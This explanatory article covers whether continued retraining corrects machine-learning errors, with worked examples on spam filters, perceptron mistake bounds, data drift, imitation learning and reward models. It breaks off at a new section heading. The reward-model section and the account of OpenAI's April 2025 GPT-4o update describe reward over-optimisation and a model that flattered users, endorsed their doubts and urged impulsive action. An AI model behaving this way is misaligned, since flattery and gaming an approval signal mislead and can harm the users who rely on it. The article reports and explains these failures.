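# Whether continued retraining can correct errors in machine learning models

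## What it means for retraining to correct an error

Retraining is any training a machine learning model undergoes after its initial training. Developers retrain models to add knowledge and adapt them to new uses. Retraining is also their usual remedy for mistakes, on the same reasoning as in teaching, that a learner shown its errors often enough will stop making them. Whether this works for a model depends on why it made the mistake and on how strictly "corrected" is defined.

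### What a training step does

A spam filter is small enough to show how retraining works. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) describes a common design for sorting text, which gives each word in a vocabulary a number called a weight. A spam filter of this kind adds up the weights of the words in a message, subtracts a threshold, and sends the message to the spam folder if the resulting score is above zero. A model for one standard collection of news stories has 47,152 weights, one for each word in the vocabulary. Large language models have billions of weights and use far more complicated arithmetic to turn them into output, but training adjusts the weights on the same principle.

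A loss function turns each mistake into a number. Write h for the score and y for the true label, +1 for spam and −1 for honest mail. A common loss is then log(1 + e^(−hy)), which is near zero when the score is firmly on the right side and grows as the score moves to the wrong one. To reduce it, the training program picks an example, works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight (the gradient), and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

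new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss on that example

Suppose a spam message contains four vocabulary words and scores −1, so the filter lets it through. Its loss is 1.31. With a step size of 0.5 and the threshold held constant, one step raises the weight of each of the four words by about 0.37. The message now scores 0.46 and goes to the spam folder, and its loss falls to 0.49. Because each weight applies to every message containing that word, the same step can both help and harm the filtering of other messages. It raises the score of another spam message with the same four words by just as much, but it also moves a legitimate message containing two of them 0.73 closer to the spam folder.

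Low loss on the training examples is only a stand-in for what developers want. Bottou and colleagues distinguish empirical risk, the average loss on those examples, from expected risk, the average loss over everything the model could meet. They illustrate the difference with a classifier that memorises its training set, returning the stored label for any text in it and an arbitrary label for any other text. This classifier makes no errors on the training set but is useless on new text.

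### Kinds of training, and what happens after release

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the three stages of training that language models usually go through and gives their loss functions. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and the loss is high when it gave the actual next token a low probability. Fine-tuning applies much the same loss to a smaller, chosen set of instructions and target responses. Both of these stages supply the right answer, or at least one to imitate. In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training adjusts it using only the scores they receive. In one common version, the scores come from a second model that has learned people's preferences.

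A developer who wants to change a finished model can continue training from its existing weights or start again from scratch on revised data. Chen and colleagues regard repeating the pretraining of a large model as too expensive for frequent updates. Continued training is cheaper but risks forgetting, which is the loss of performance on earlier material. Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022) point out in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* that a model trained from scratch may differ drastically from the original and lack properties its owners wanted to keep, because training begins from random weights and takes its examples in random order.

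Most deployed language models do not learn between releases. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never updates the weights behind an existing model name. A changed model gets a new name, although changes to the surrounding software can still cause small differences in an existing model's behaviour. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, who work for a company that builds memory systems for AI agents, write that updates are rare because they require training infrastructure, risk making the model forget what it has learned, and need a new cycle of evaluation and safety testing each time.

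Correcting a chatbot in conversation does not change its weights. The chatbot may do better for the rest of the conversation through in-context learning, because the correction is now part of its input. If the software stores notes for the chatbot to look up, it may also seem to remember the correction next week, but deleting the notes removes the improvement. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares such notes to the tattoos of the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories. Tablan and colleagues stored lessons from corrected failures and raised the success rate of one model, Claude Sonnet 5, on simulated banking-service tasks from about 25% to 40%.

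At least one software company, Cursor, updates a model much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a coding model that can receive new weights every five hours. The company collects users' interactions with the current version, converts their reactions into scores, adjusts the weights, tests the result for regressions (cases that the previous version got right and the new one gets wrong) and releases it. The weights still do not change between releases.

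### Where errors come from

More training "of the same kind" means more steps with the same model, the same objective and the same sort of data. Whether that helps depends on the source of the error. Learning theory offers a partial inventory. In the form that Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, give it, the expected risk of a trained model obeys, on average,

expected risk − Bayes risk ≤ approximation error + 2 × statistical error + optimisation error

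The Bayes risk is the lowest expected risk that any predictor could reach, and it comes from noise in the task. Suppose two people receive the same newsletter, and one wants it while the other reports it as spam. A filter that uses only the text must misclassify the newsletter for one of them, however much it is trained. Adding information about the recipient might prevent the error, but it would also change the task.

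Approximation error arises when the model is too small or too simple to represent the answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. Whether the sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model predicts the next word from "out of" alone. If the two sentences are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. Fixing this requires a model that uses more of the preceding words, because a trigram model trained on more text would still use only "out of".

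Statistical error comes from having too little data, so that the examples misrepresent the world. New examples reduce it slowly. For any one predictor, the standard bound on the gap between empirical and expected risk shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times the data. Further passes over the same examples add no information. Some facts also have no pattern to learn. Nobody can infer a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, and Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should be expected, after pretraining alone, to give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts.

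More training is the obvious remedy for optimisation error, because training stopped before it found the best available weights for its examples. Even so, Bottou and colleagues note that stopping early often gives better results on unseen data, since the last improvements tend to fit chance features of the training set. For deep networks, training also has no practical guarantee of finding the best weights, however long it runs.

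The inequality assumes that the loss measures what people want and that the world does not change. If the objective is wrong, more training makes a model better at the wrong thing. Kalai and colleagues give the example of tests that award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined do this in their main scoring. On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. If a wrong answer lost nine points, the same guess would lose eight on average. Developers who train towards such tests teach their models to guess instead of answering "I don't know". Wrong labels in the training data do similar harm, because the loss then rewards the wrong answer directly.

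The remaining cause of error is drift, which happens when the world changes after a model is trained. For example, a spam filter that worked last year begins to miss spam when spammers find new wording. More training on last year's mail does not fix this, but training on current mail does, until the wording changes again.

An error seldom shows which of these causes produced it. A fake invoice in the inbox could result from a missing example, a bad label or a new trick. In *Improving Automated Retraining of Machine-Learning Models*, Brower-Sinning criticizes common automatic retraining systems because they refit the old model to new data without any information about why it was performing poorly. Such systems may apply the right remedy, but only by chance.

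### Four tests of a lasting correction

Suppose the filter has let through a fake parcel notice, and its developers retrain it. In the weakest sense, the error is corrected if the filter now catches this message, a test that the memorising classifier passes. A second test is whether retraining fixes the whole error class, meaning all the inputs that the model gets wrong for the same reason, including parcel scams that criminals have yet to write. Third, retraining must preserve what the filter already gets right, so that genuine courier notices still arrive. Tanno and colleagues require all three when they define the repair of a model, which they compare to medical treatment that should cure the complaint without harming healthy tissue.

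Researchers measure these properties under various names. In work on model editing, which alters a model's weights to change particular facts, they are called reliability, generalisation and locality. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) defines them compactly. Since nobody can list every case in an error class, developers always test generalisation on a sample they kept out of training. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) did this for an image classifier. It fine-tuned the classifier on failures that users had found, then tested it on 50 fresh images from each faulty topic, on the classifier's original type of data, and on 19 contrasting topics where a crude fix might have caused new errors. The fixes carried over to the fresh images, and performance did not fall on the original type of data or the contrasting topics.

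The fourth test is whether the fix survives whatever training comes next. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2022) partly measure this in *On Continual Model Refinement in Out-of-Distribution Data Streams*. They repeatedly update a question-answering model on its latest errors and measure how many of those it now gets right, but they also retest it on questions from earlier rounds.

A correction that works at first can be lost in later training. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts in several language models and then fine-tuned the models on other material, in 254 configurations. In one case with Llama 2, the success rate of 1,000 edits fell from 93% to 50%. Results varied widely, and with a different editing method and the older model GPT-J, full fine-tuning lowered the success rate of 1,000 edits only from 99.1% to 98.7%. Editing is more targeted than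 retraining, so these figures do not carry over directly, but they are enough reason to test separately whether a correction survives further training.

### Convergence and maintenance

Two models can have the same low error today for different reasons. One has converged towards the lowest error the task allows and would stay there if all correction stopped. The other's error holds steady only while retraining continues.

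The spam filter can be in either position. This example uses invented numbers to show how its error changes over time in each. The error starts 16 percentage points above the lowest possible level, and each week's retraining removes half of the excess. In one office the spam never changes, while in another new spam tricks add two points to the error every week. Both offices stop retraining after week 5.

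| Excess error (points) by week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam stays the same | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Spam keeps changing | 16 | 10 | 7 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 10.4 |

With changing spam, the excess settles at 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 points, where the weekly gain equals the weekly loss. Retraining that removed three quarters of the excess each week would lower this to about 2.7 points, but never to zero. While retraining continues, both curves fall and flatten, so someone who watches only the live filter could take either for convergence. Telling them apart requires setting aside a copy of the filter, stopping its training, and continuing to score it on new mail.

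An error curve can also flatten at too high a level and stay there after training stops, as the trigram model's does. The model has reached an error floor, the level below which more training of the same kind cannot bring its error. Because that floor is higher than the task allows, the model is not competent, even though its error is stable.

### The argument that retraining leads to competence

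The hopeful view of retraining is that corrections accumulate. Each round corrects some errors, corrected errors do not come back, and so after enough rounds hardly any remain. This conclusion depends on five premises all being true. If any one of them fails, retraining may still be well worth doing, but the argument shows at most that it keeps errors from increasing or reduces them to a level below which they do not fall.

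1. *A correct solution is within the model's reach and stays correct.* Some setting of the weights must produce the right answers from the information the model receives, and those answers must not change while training is still looking for them.
2. *The training signal tells right from wrong.* Whatever steers the training, be it labels, ratings or automatic checks, must favour the better output, including in the cases where the model currently errs.
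3. *What the model learns from corrected cases extends to their whole class.* Otherwise each round clears a list of known failures and leaves the supply of similar ones untouched.
4. *The model loses nothing it already had right.* If forgetting undoes old successes as fast as training adds new ones, every round can meet its own target while the total number of errors stands still.
5. *The model can go on learning.* The thousandth round has to be able to change the model as effectively as the first, which requires the network to keep its plasticity, its ability to learn from new data.

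## When repeated training converges and when it can only keep pace

When the first premise holds, meaning that a correct solution is within reach and stays correct, retraining can succeed completely. One simple learning method has been proven to make only a limited number of mistakes in this case. When the solution is out of reach or keeps changing, the same method can keep correcting itself forever.

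### A proof that correction can finish

The perceptron, which Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, is the spam filter described earlier with a simpler training step. The training program shows the filter one message at a time and changes nothing if the filter classifies it correctly. After a mistake, it adjusts the weights:

new w = w + y·x

Here w is the list of weights, x is the list of numbers that describe the message, and y is the label, +1 or −1 as before. The filter computes a message's score, w·x, by multiplying each weight by the matching number in x and adding the results. The threshold can be treated as one more weight, whose input always equals 1.

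Novikoff published the proof in 1962, and *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) restates it. The proof assumes that no message's list x is longer than R, where length means the square root of the sum of the squares. It also assumes that a separating rule exists, meaning a list of weights v of length 1 that puts every message on the right side of zero by at least a margin γ, so that y(v·x) ≥ γ. The training program is not given v. It starts with every weight at zero, and M is the number of mistakes so far.

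1. *Every mistake moves w in the direction of v.* The update adds y·x to w, so it adds y(v·x) to v·w. That is at least γ. After M mistakes, v·w ≥ Mγ.
2. *The weights cannot grow quickly.* After a mistake, the squared length of w becomes |w|² + 2y(w·x) + |x|². The middle term is zero or negative, because the filter has just put x on the wrong side, and the last term is at most R². After M mistakes, therefore, |w|² ≤ MR², or |w| ≤ R√M.
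3. *The two limits collide.* Since v has length 1, v·w cannot exceed |w|. So Mγ ≤ R√M, which rearranges to M ≤ (R/γ)².

With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes. If the margin is half as wide, the limit rises to 400. The limit does not depend on the number of messages or their order. It holds even on an endless stream of new mail, as long as one rule v separates all of it with the same margin, so the result covers the whole error class.

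The proof does not establish when the last mistake will occur. If the instructive messages are rare, the hundredth mistake may come after ten million correct answers, and nobody watching the stream can know that it was the last. Convergence is easier to confirm on a finite training set, because one complete pass without a mistake leaves the weights unchanged, so every later pass will also be free of mistakes.

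### When no correct rule is within reach

The proof works only if v exists. Suppose that genuine messages from a bank contain both the bank's name and the customer's account number, personal mail contains neither, and scams contain exactly one of the two, a pattern called exclusive-or. Let a be the weight on the name, b the weight on the number, and c the weight on the constant input. To classify every message correctly, the filter needs c and a + b + c to be negative, for the two kinds of honest mail, and a + c and b + c to be positive, for the two kinds of scam. No weights can do this, because both pairs add up to a + b + 2c, which would have to be negative and positive at once.

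The table shows the perceptron's behaviour on these four messages. The perceptron starts with all weights at zero, and a score of exactly zero counts as a mistake.

| Message contains | Right answer | Score | Weights after the update (name, number, constant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Honest | 0 | 0, 0, −1 |
| Name only | Spam | −1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Number only | Spam | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Both | Honest | 3 | 0, 0, 0 |

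The filter gets all four messages wrong and ends the pass with the weights it started with, so every later pass will repeat the first. Each of the first three updates corrects the filter's answer on the message that prompted it, so a developer who checked only that message would see steady success. A different order of messages would give a different sequence of weights, but every pass would still contain at least one mistake.

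More training of the same kind cannot fix this, but adding a fourth input that equals 1 when a message contains both the name and the number can. The rule name + number − 2 × both − 0.5 then separates the messages, with a margin of 0.2 once v is scaled to length 1. The longest message has length 2, so the perceptron can make at most 100 mistakes. Trained on the same messages in the same order, it makes 29, the last in the eleventh pass. Networks with several layers can learn such combinations of inputs, so they can learn exclusive-or, though a network can still lack the size or the information for a harder task.

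Real data seldom has a perfect separating rule. Mohri and Rostamizadeh prove a looser bound for data without one, (R/γ + √L)², where L is the total amount by which an imperfect rule falls short of the margin on the messages that triggered updates. If a perfect rule exists, L is zero and the bound reduces to Novikoff's. If even the best rule misclassifies a steady share of the mail, L can grow for as long as mail arrives, and the bound no longer implies that mistakes will end.

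### Learning curves and their floors

For most models there is no mistake bound worth having, so developers measure how the error falls as they add training data. A curve of this form often fits the measurements:

L(n) = L∞ + a·n^(−b)

L(n) is the error after training on n examples, a sets the scale of the part that training can remove, and the exponent b sets how fast that part shrinks. L∞ is the floor, the error that would remain after unlimited data. If the floor is 2%, a is 1 and b is 0.5, the error is 12% after 100 examples, 3% after 10,000 and 2.1% after a million. Each hundredfold increase in data cuts the removable part to a tenth and leaves the floor unchanged. Halving the removable part takes four times the data when b is 0.5, but about a thousand times the data when b is 0.1.

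The curve cannot show how much of the floor is Bayes risk and how much is approximation error. The filter with three weights can get at most three of the four exclusive-or messages right, so its lowest achievable error is 25%. With the fourth input, that error is zero. A flat curve is therefore a reason to stop adding data, but it does not show that the remaining error is inherent to the task.

Estimating a floor is also risky because it requires extrapolation. In the example above, the error is 5.2% after 1,000 examples and 3% after 10,000. A curve with no floor passes through the same two points if its exponent is about 0.24. At 100,000 examples the two curves are still close, at 2.3% with the floor and 1.7% without it, but by a million they differ by a factor of two. With noisy measurements over a narrow range, a developer may be unable to tell a model that will keep improving from one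 that has almost finished.

### A target that moves

So far the right answers have stayed put. To see what happens when they do not, take a single number that the filter needs, such as the ideal threshold, and let it wander. Each week the training program gets a measurement of the ideal threshold, which contains random noise with variance r. The program moves its own estimate a fraction α of the way towards the measurement. Then the ideal threshold shifts by a random amount with variance q. Writing "error" for the estimate minus the ideal value, the effect of one week is

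new error = (1 − α) × old error + α × noise − shift

The noise and the shift average zero and are independent of each other and of the old error. The variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances, and a multiplier counts squared, so the error variance V changes as follows:

new V = (1 − α)²V + α²r + q

For α between 0 and 1, V settles where the new value equals the old one. Putting V on both sides and collecting terms gives V × (1 − (1 − α)²) = α²r + q. Since 1 − (1 − α)² equals α(2 − α), the steady error variance is

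V = (α²r + q) / (α(2 − α))

The two terms in the numerator reflect a tradeoff in step size. A larger step follows the target more closely but averages away less of the noise. The table uses r = 1 and q = 0.01.

| Step size α | Part due to noise | Part due to movement | Steady error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.503 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.013 | 0.35 |

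If the target stood still, q would be zero and only the noise column would remain. Making α smaller could then bring the error arbitrarily close to zero, given enough time. With a moving target, making α too small increases the error. At α = 0.001 the steady variance is about 5, roughly ten times its value at α = 0.01. The best step size for these numbers is about 0.095, which gives a minimum variance of about 0.105. When the shifts are small compared with the noise, the minimum is close to √(qr), so cutting the variance of the shifts to a quarter only halves the minimum.

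In this case, retraining is only maintenance. If the program stops when the variance is 0.105, the variance grows by 0.01 each week and exceeds 1 after 90 weeks.

Developers of larger systems face the same choice when they decide how much old data to keep. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a model that predicts how fast training jobs will run on different hardware. A scheduled process retrains the model every night on the last 30 days of data, about 750,000 job attempts. A shorter window would let the model react faster to change but leave less data to average over, much like a larger α.

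### How quickly models go stale

The derivation shows that a moving target can prevent convergence, but how much this matters depends on how fast real targets move. *When to Retrain* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. In abrupt drift, the relation changes all at once, as when a fraud pattern changes overnight. In gradual drift, the old pattern slowly gives way to the new one. In recurring drift, patterns alternate, as weekday and weekend patterns do. Retraining can converge again after an abrupt change if a long stable period follows, but not during gradual drift that never ends.

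In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to measure how models deteriorate with age across several fields. They combined four standard types of model with 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. For each of the 128 combinations, they simulated 20,000 deployments, training a model on one year of data and testing it after a randomly chosen delay. They chose data without sudden jumps and included only combinations that predicted well at first. Even so, 91% of the combinations got worse with age. Some declined slowly, while others worked well for a year or more and then failed abruptly. In some, the typical error stayed modest but the spread of errors widened.

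Vela and colleagues found that on the same dataset a neural network began to fail after a year while a linear model stayed accurate. This shows that models differ in how much a given change increases their error, but it doesn't quite support their conclusion that drift in the data cannot by itself explain this ageing. A frozen model has the same expected error at every age if the distribution doesn't change, so something about the inputs or the answers must have changed. A random forest, for example, averages outcomes from its training data, so it cannot predict a share price higher than any in that data, while a linear model may follow the price upwards. The simulations did not retrain any model after deployment, so they measure the need for maintenance and not how well maintenance works.

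*Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) examines retraining in eight set-ups for forecasting demand in district heating networks. The set-ups were trained on data from 2020 and then either left unchanged or retrained whenever a statistical test detected drift. On average, retraining reduced the error by 4.4% in 2021, and the benefit grew each year, reaching 18.4% in 2024. The size of the benefit had no consistent relation to the measured amount of drift, which fits the finding of Vela and colleagues that inspecting the data is a poor way to predict how well a model will perform.

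How often a model needs retraining varies widely, sometimes even within one product. *Drafting for the Players* (2026) replays 2.8 years of an online team game, through 36 versions of the software, to test a model that evaluates each team's choice of characters. Without any maintenance, the model's accuracy over the whole period averaged 1.00 percentage point lower than with retraining after every version. Retraining only every sixth version, about twice a year, reduced that loss to 0.06 points. The companion model of individual players became outdated much faster. It lost a fifth of the accuracy it added when its records were a week out of date, and 40% when they were a month out of date. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) reports that in a factory making semiconductor materials, retraining after every 100 batches brought only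 marginal improvement, and that keeping up with either sudden or gradual change required more frequent retraining.

The largest test of this kind for language models is *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025). It used 114 snapshots of the web, from May 2013 to July 2024, and revealed them in order to a model with 3 billion weights. The model trained at length on the earliest snapshot, then received a fixed amount of further training for each later one. For comparison, the researchers trained seven models from scratch, each on all the data up to a different cutoff date, with the cutoffs roughly two years apart. They scored every model by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, and compared each score with that of a model trained on all the snapshots.

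The best recipe for continued training used old material for half of each month's training, to prevent forgetting, and reduced the step size over the years. It was level with the reference model on months it had already trained on, and its perplexity was 1.6% higher on the current month. It matched the series of models trained from scratch with 2.6 times less computation. But on months still to come, its perplexity was 17% above the reference, compared with 18% for the models trained from scratch. None of the methods tested on the 3-billion-weight model got this figure below about 16%. The reference model had the advantage of having trained on text from those months, which is impossible when the text doesn't exist yet. Still, ten years of monthly updates produced a model that was up to date and then began to go out of date, as its predecessors had.

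The same experiment suggests that whether retraining converges depends on the subject. Li and colleagues also tested a model trained with a simpler recipe, without old material, on more specialised text. Its perplexity was 1.3% above the reference on future answers from a mathematics forum, but 19% above on future documentation for PyTorch, a software library that changes quickly. A description of last year's software may no longer be correct, whereas old proofs remain so. One model can therefore be close to convergence on some topics and need permanent maintenance on others, and an average score over all topics will hide the difference.

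### When retraining does not restore performance

The tracking formula assumes that every correction moves the estimate in roughly the right direction. Wang and Machida, in *Maintaining Performance of a Machine Learning System Against Imperfect Retraining*, study cases where this assumption fails. They distinguish retraining that makes a model worse, for instance because the new data is scarce or unrepresentative, from retraining that improves one model without helping the larger system around it.

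*Exploiting the Availability-Continuity Trade-off in Imperfect Retraining of Machine Learning Systems*, a later paper from the same team, reports two examples of the second case. One experiment used a system that locates cars from a pair of camera images. A first model compares the two images to estimate distance, and a second model uses those estimates to find the cars. A new version of the first model lowered its average error from 1.28 to 1.21. Most of the gain came from objects within 10 metres, but cars are usually far from the camera, and beyond 20 metres the error rose from 1.42 to 1.50. The second model's score for locating cars in three dimensions fell from 44.75 to 42.62, even after it was retrained on the new estimates.

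In the other experiment, a text classifier fed its features into a second classifier. A replacement for the first classifier was more accurate on its own (87.3%, up from 86.9%) but lowered the accuracy of the whole system from 92.4% to 92.1%. The system's accuracy fell much more on posts about crime, from 91.7% to 86.0%.

The first experiment changed the loss function, and the second swapped one type of network for another. Neither retrained a model on fresh data, so the results do not show how often routine retraining goes wrong. They do show that a lower average error in one component does not guarantee a better system, which matters because automatic retraining usually checks that kind of average. Wang and Machida compare two policies: retraining a component whenever it falls below its own standard, or only when the final output does. Which policy keeps the system working more of the time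 depends on how quickly the components degrade and how often a repair does harm. Wang and Machida assumed values for these rates because they found no published measurements.

### Drift that follows a pattern

The wandering threshold was a hard case by design, because its shifts were random and could not be predicted from past ones. Much real change is more regular. Heating demand rises every winter, and office mail looks different at weekends. If a model can learn the pattern of change, its target is effectively fixed, because the pattern stays the same.

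The Future Learning Collective (2022), in *Prospective Learning*, conjectured that some sequences of tasks can be learned by a method that learns how the tasks change, but not by one that assumes the future will match the past. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) developed this idea into a theory in a paper also titled *Prospective Learning*. In their framework, a learner uses past data to choose a sequence of predictors, one for each future moment, and is scored by their average loss over the entire future. The lowest score achievable with the same data is the analogue of the Bayes risk.

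Their simplest example has no inputs except time. Suppose the right answer is 1 with probability 20% at odd steps and 80% at even steps. Over the long run half of all answers are 1, so any fixed prediction is wrong half the time, however much data the learner has. A learner that predicts 0 at odd steps and 1 at even steps is wrong only 20% of the time, the lowest rate possible.

In practice, the model only needs the time as an extra input, encoded as waves of different frequencies, and training is otherwise unchanged. De Silva and colleagues prove that a learner of this type approaches the lowest possible risk under two conditions. The set of predictors available to it must grow to include some close to the best, and its average loss on past data must become a reliable guide to its average future loss. The first condition has the same role as the separating rule in the perceptron proof. The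 second requires past data to contain enough of the pattern.

The tests used sequences of 50,000 examples. In one task, the right label was the sign of a number for 20 steps, then the opposite sign for the next 20, and so on. This is exclusive-or again, with the phase of the cycle as one input and the sign as the other. A fixed rule that ignores the time can do no better than chance. The prospective learner, which used the time, reached zero error and stayed there through later switches. Three standard methods, including one that continually updated the network on the latest examples, kept making bursts of errors when the task switched because they had to relearn it each time. On image-recognition tasks that changed every 10 steps, the prospective learner again came close to the best possible error, and the other methods did not.

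So convergence is sometimes possible with a moving target, and the first premise can hold under some kinds of drift, though how many is less clear. The researchers built the tasks so that the changes were predictable, and they write that the method's practical uses remain to be seen. The error can also depend on where the time enters the network. On one set of images, feeding it into the first layer instead of a late one raised the error by almost 20 percentage points. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (2025) extends the approach to decision trees and a simulated search for food, and describes the results as preliminary.

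Another way to keep a model current without retraining it is to give it recent measurements as input. The two best forecasters in the heating study, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, work this way. Neither had been trained on the heating networks' data, yet both outperformed the other eight set-ups even when those were retrained. A rule such as "tomorrow will resemble recent days with similar weather" can remain correct for years while demand changes, so the weights can stay the same as long as someone keeps supplying new measurements.

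Some drift cannot be learned in advance. Spammers who change their wording because a filter has started catching them follow no timetable. A later section covers the further problems that arise when a model influences its own data. Even a known pattern may help only briefly. De Silva and colleagues describe a process that switches between two states with a probability of 90% at every step. Anyone who knows the current state can predict the next one with 90% accuracy, but the advantage shrinks with each step further ahead, and no method can predict the distant future better than chance. If each step counts 10% less than the one before, the lowest possible error is about 36%, and reaching it requires a fresh observation of the current state.

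## Which training signals can teach a model what it gets wrong

In the spam examples, each message came with a label, so the right answer was available after every mistake. Most tasks that people give to robots and language models have no such label until somebody supplies one. Developers can record an expert doing the task, ask people to rate the model's output, or write a program that checks it. The second premise requires the resulting signal to favour the better output in the cases where the model errs. It fails if the signal favours the wrong output or carries no information about those cases.

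### Learning from demonstrations

A simple way to teach a task with many steps, such as driving, is to record an expert and train a model to predict the expert's action in each situation. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why this often works badly. The recordings contain only situations that the expert gets into. After a mistake, the model may be in a situation that the expert would have avoided, where it has no example to follow and is likely to make another mistake.

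The harm grows faster than the length of the task. Suppose a model errs with probability ε at each step while its situation is familiar, and gets every step wrong after its first mistake. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)^t, and adding this up over all T steps gives the expected number of mistakes. With ε = 0.1% and T = 100, the model makes 4.9 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if it recovered immediately each time. Over 200 steps it makes 18.8, almost four times as many. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the general bound is

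model's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the expert's corrections in situations that the model itself reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and the training program fits a model to the recorded situations and actions.
2. The model performs the task. For every situation it reaches, the expert supplies the action that he or she would have taken.
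3. The training program adds these examples to all the earlier ones and fits a new model to the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the developers keep the model that does best in a final test.

After enough rounds, one of the models satisfies a different bound:

model's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + uTε′ + a constant

The term u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is, and the extra cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, as when a car goes over a cliff, u can grow with T and the advantage disappears. The error rate ε′ differs from ε because it is the average error of the best single model on the situations from all the rounds, which are more varied than the expert's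 own. A model too simple to copy the expert both on the road and in the ditch will have a high ε′, so the guarantee still depends on the first premise.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the car can fall off the track. A model that copied a human player's steering did not improve with more recorded laps, because the laps were much alike and showed no recoveries. With DAgger, which added about 1,000 corrected examples per round, the model stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The model that copied it kept getting stuck against obstacles, and more demonstrations again did not help. With DAgger, the model learned to get free, although it still covered only about 3,000 of the 4,200 to 4,300 units in an average stage. The gain was smaller, from 83.6% to 85.5% accuracy, in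 reading handwritten words letter by letter, where a wrong letter affects only a small part of the next input.

The games show that the situations in which a model is corrected can matter more than the amount of correction. They also show that good coverage requires an expert who can say what to do in situations that no competent player would reach. Both bounds limit only how much worse than the expert the model can do, so copying offers no way to correct the expert's own errors.

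### Learning from ratings

People can often recognise a better answer without being able to write one. Developers use this ability by showing raters pairs of answers and training a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. A common design gives each answer a score r and assumes that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, raters would choose A about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning can use these scores without a person having to judge each answer.

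The reward model is also a trained model, with its own errors. Reinforcement learning finds answers that score highly, whether or not they deserve to. If training continues long enough, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. In an invented example, an answer's true value is 2f − f², where f is how much it agrees with the user, so a little agreement is pleasant but a lot is harmful. The raters saw only answers with very little agreement, where the value rises by about two points per unit of f, so the reward model learned the score 2f.

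| Agreement f | Score from the reward model | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | −3 |

Training on the score improves the answers until f reaches 1 and harms them after that. Developers can't identify this point from the score alone, but they can look for it by collecting new ratings of the model's current answers, much as DAgger collects new corrections. They can also penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour, but that limits useful changes as well as harmful ones.

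The raters in this example judged every answer correctly. Real raters may like an answer because it is confident or flattering, and then even a perfect prediction of their choices rewards confidence or flattery instead of correctness. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that a reward which favours length and confidence over accuracy pushes a model towards detailed fabrications.

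### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the users' feedback probably made the flattery worse because it can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

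The tests before release did not stop the update. OpenAI's standard evaluations of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the users had reacted well. The trial was a poor check on a model trained partly on users' approval, because a flattering model will tend to do well when the test is whether users like it.

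OpenAI first changed the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, then restored the previous version of the model. Further training on the same rewards would probably have strengthened the flattery. The company also promised to refine its training techniques to discourage flattery, and it began adding tests for flattery to its release process. Its early assessment does not separate the effect of the thumbs-up reward from the effects of the other changes, so the case is better evidence about the combined signal than about any one part.

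### Answers that a program can check

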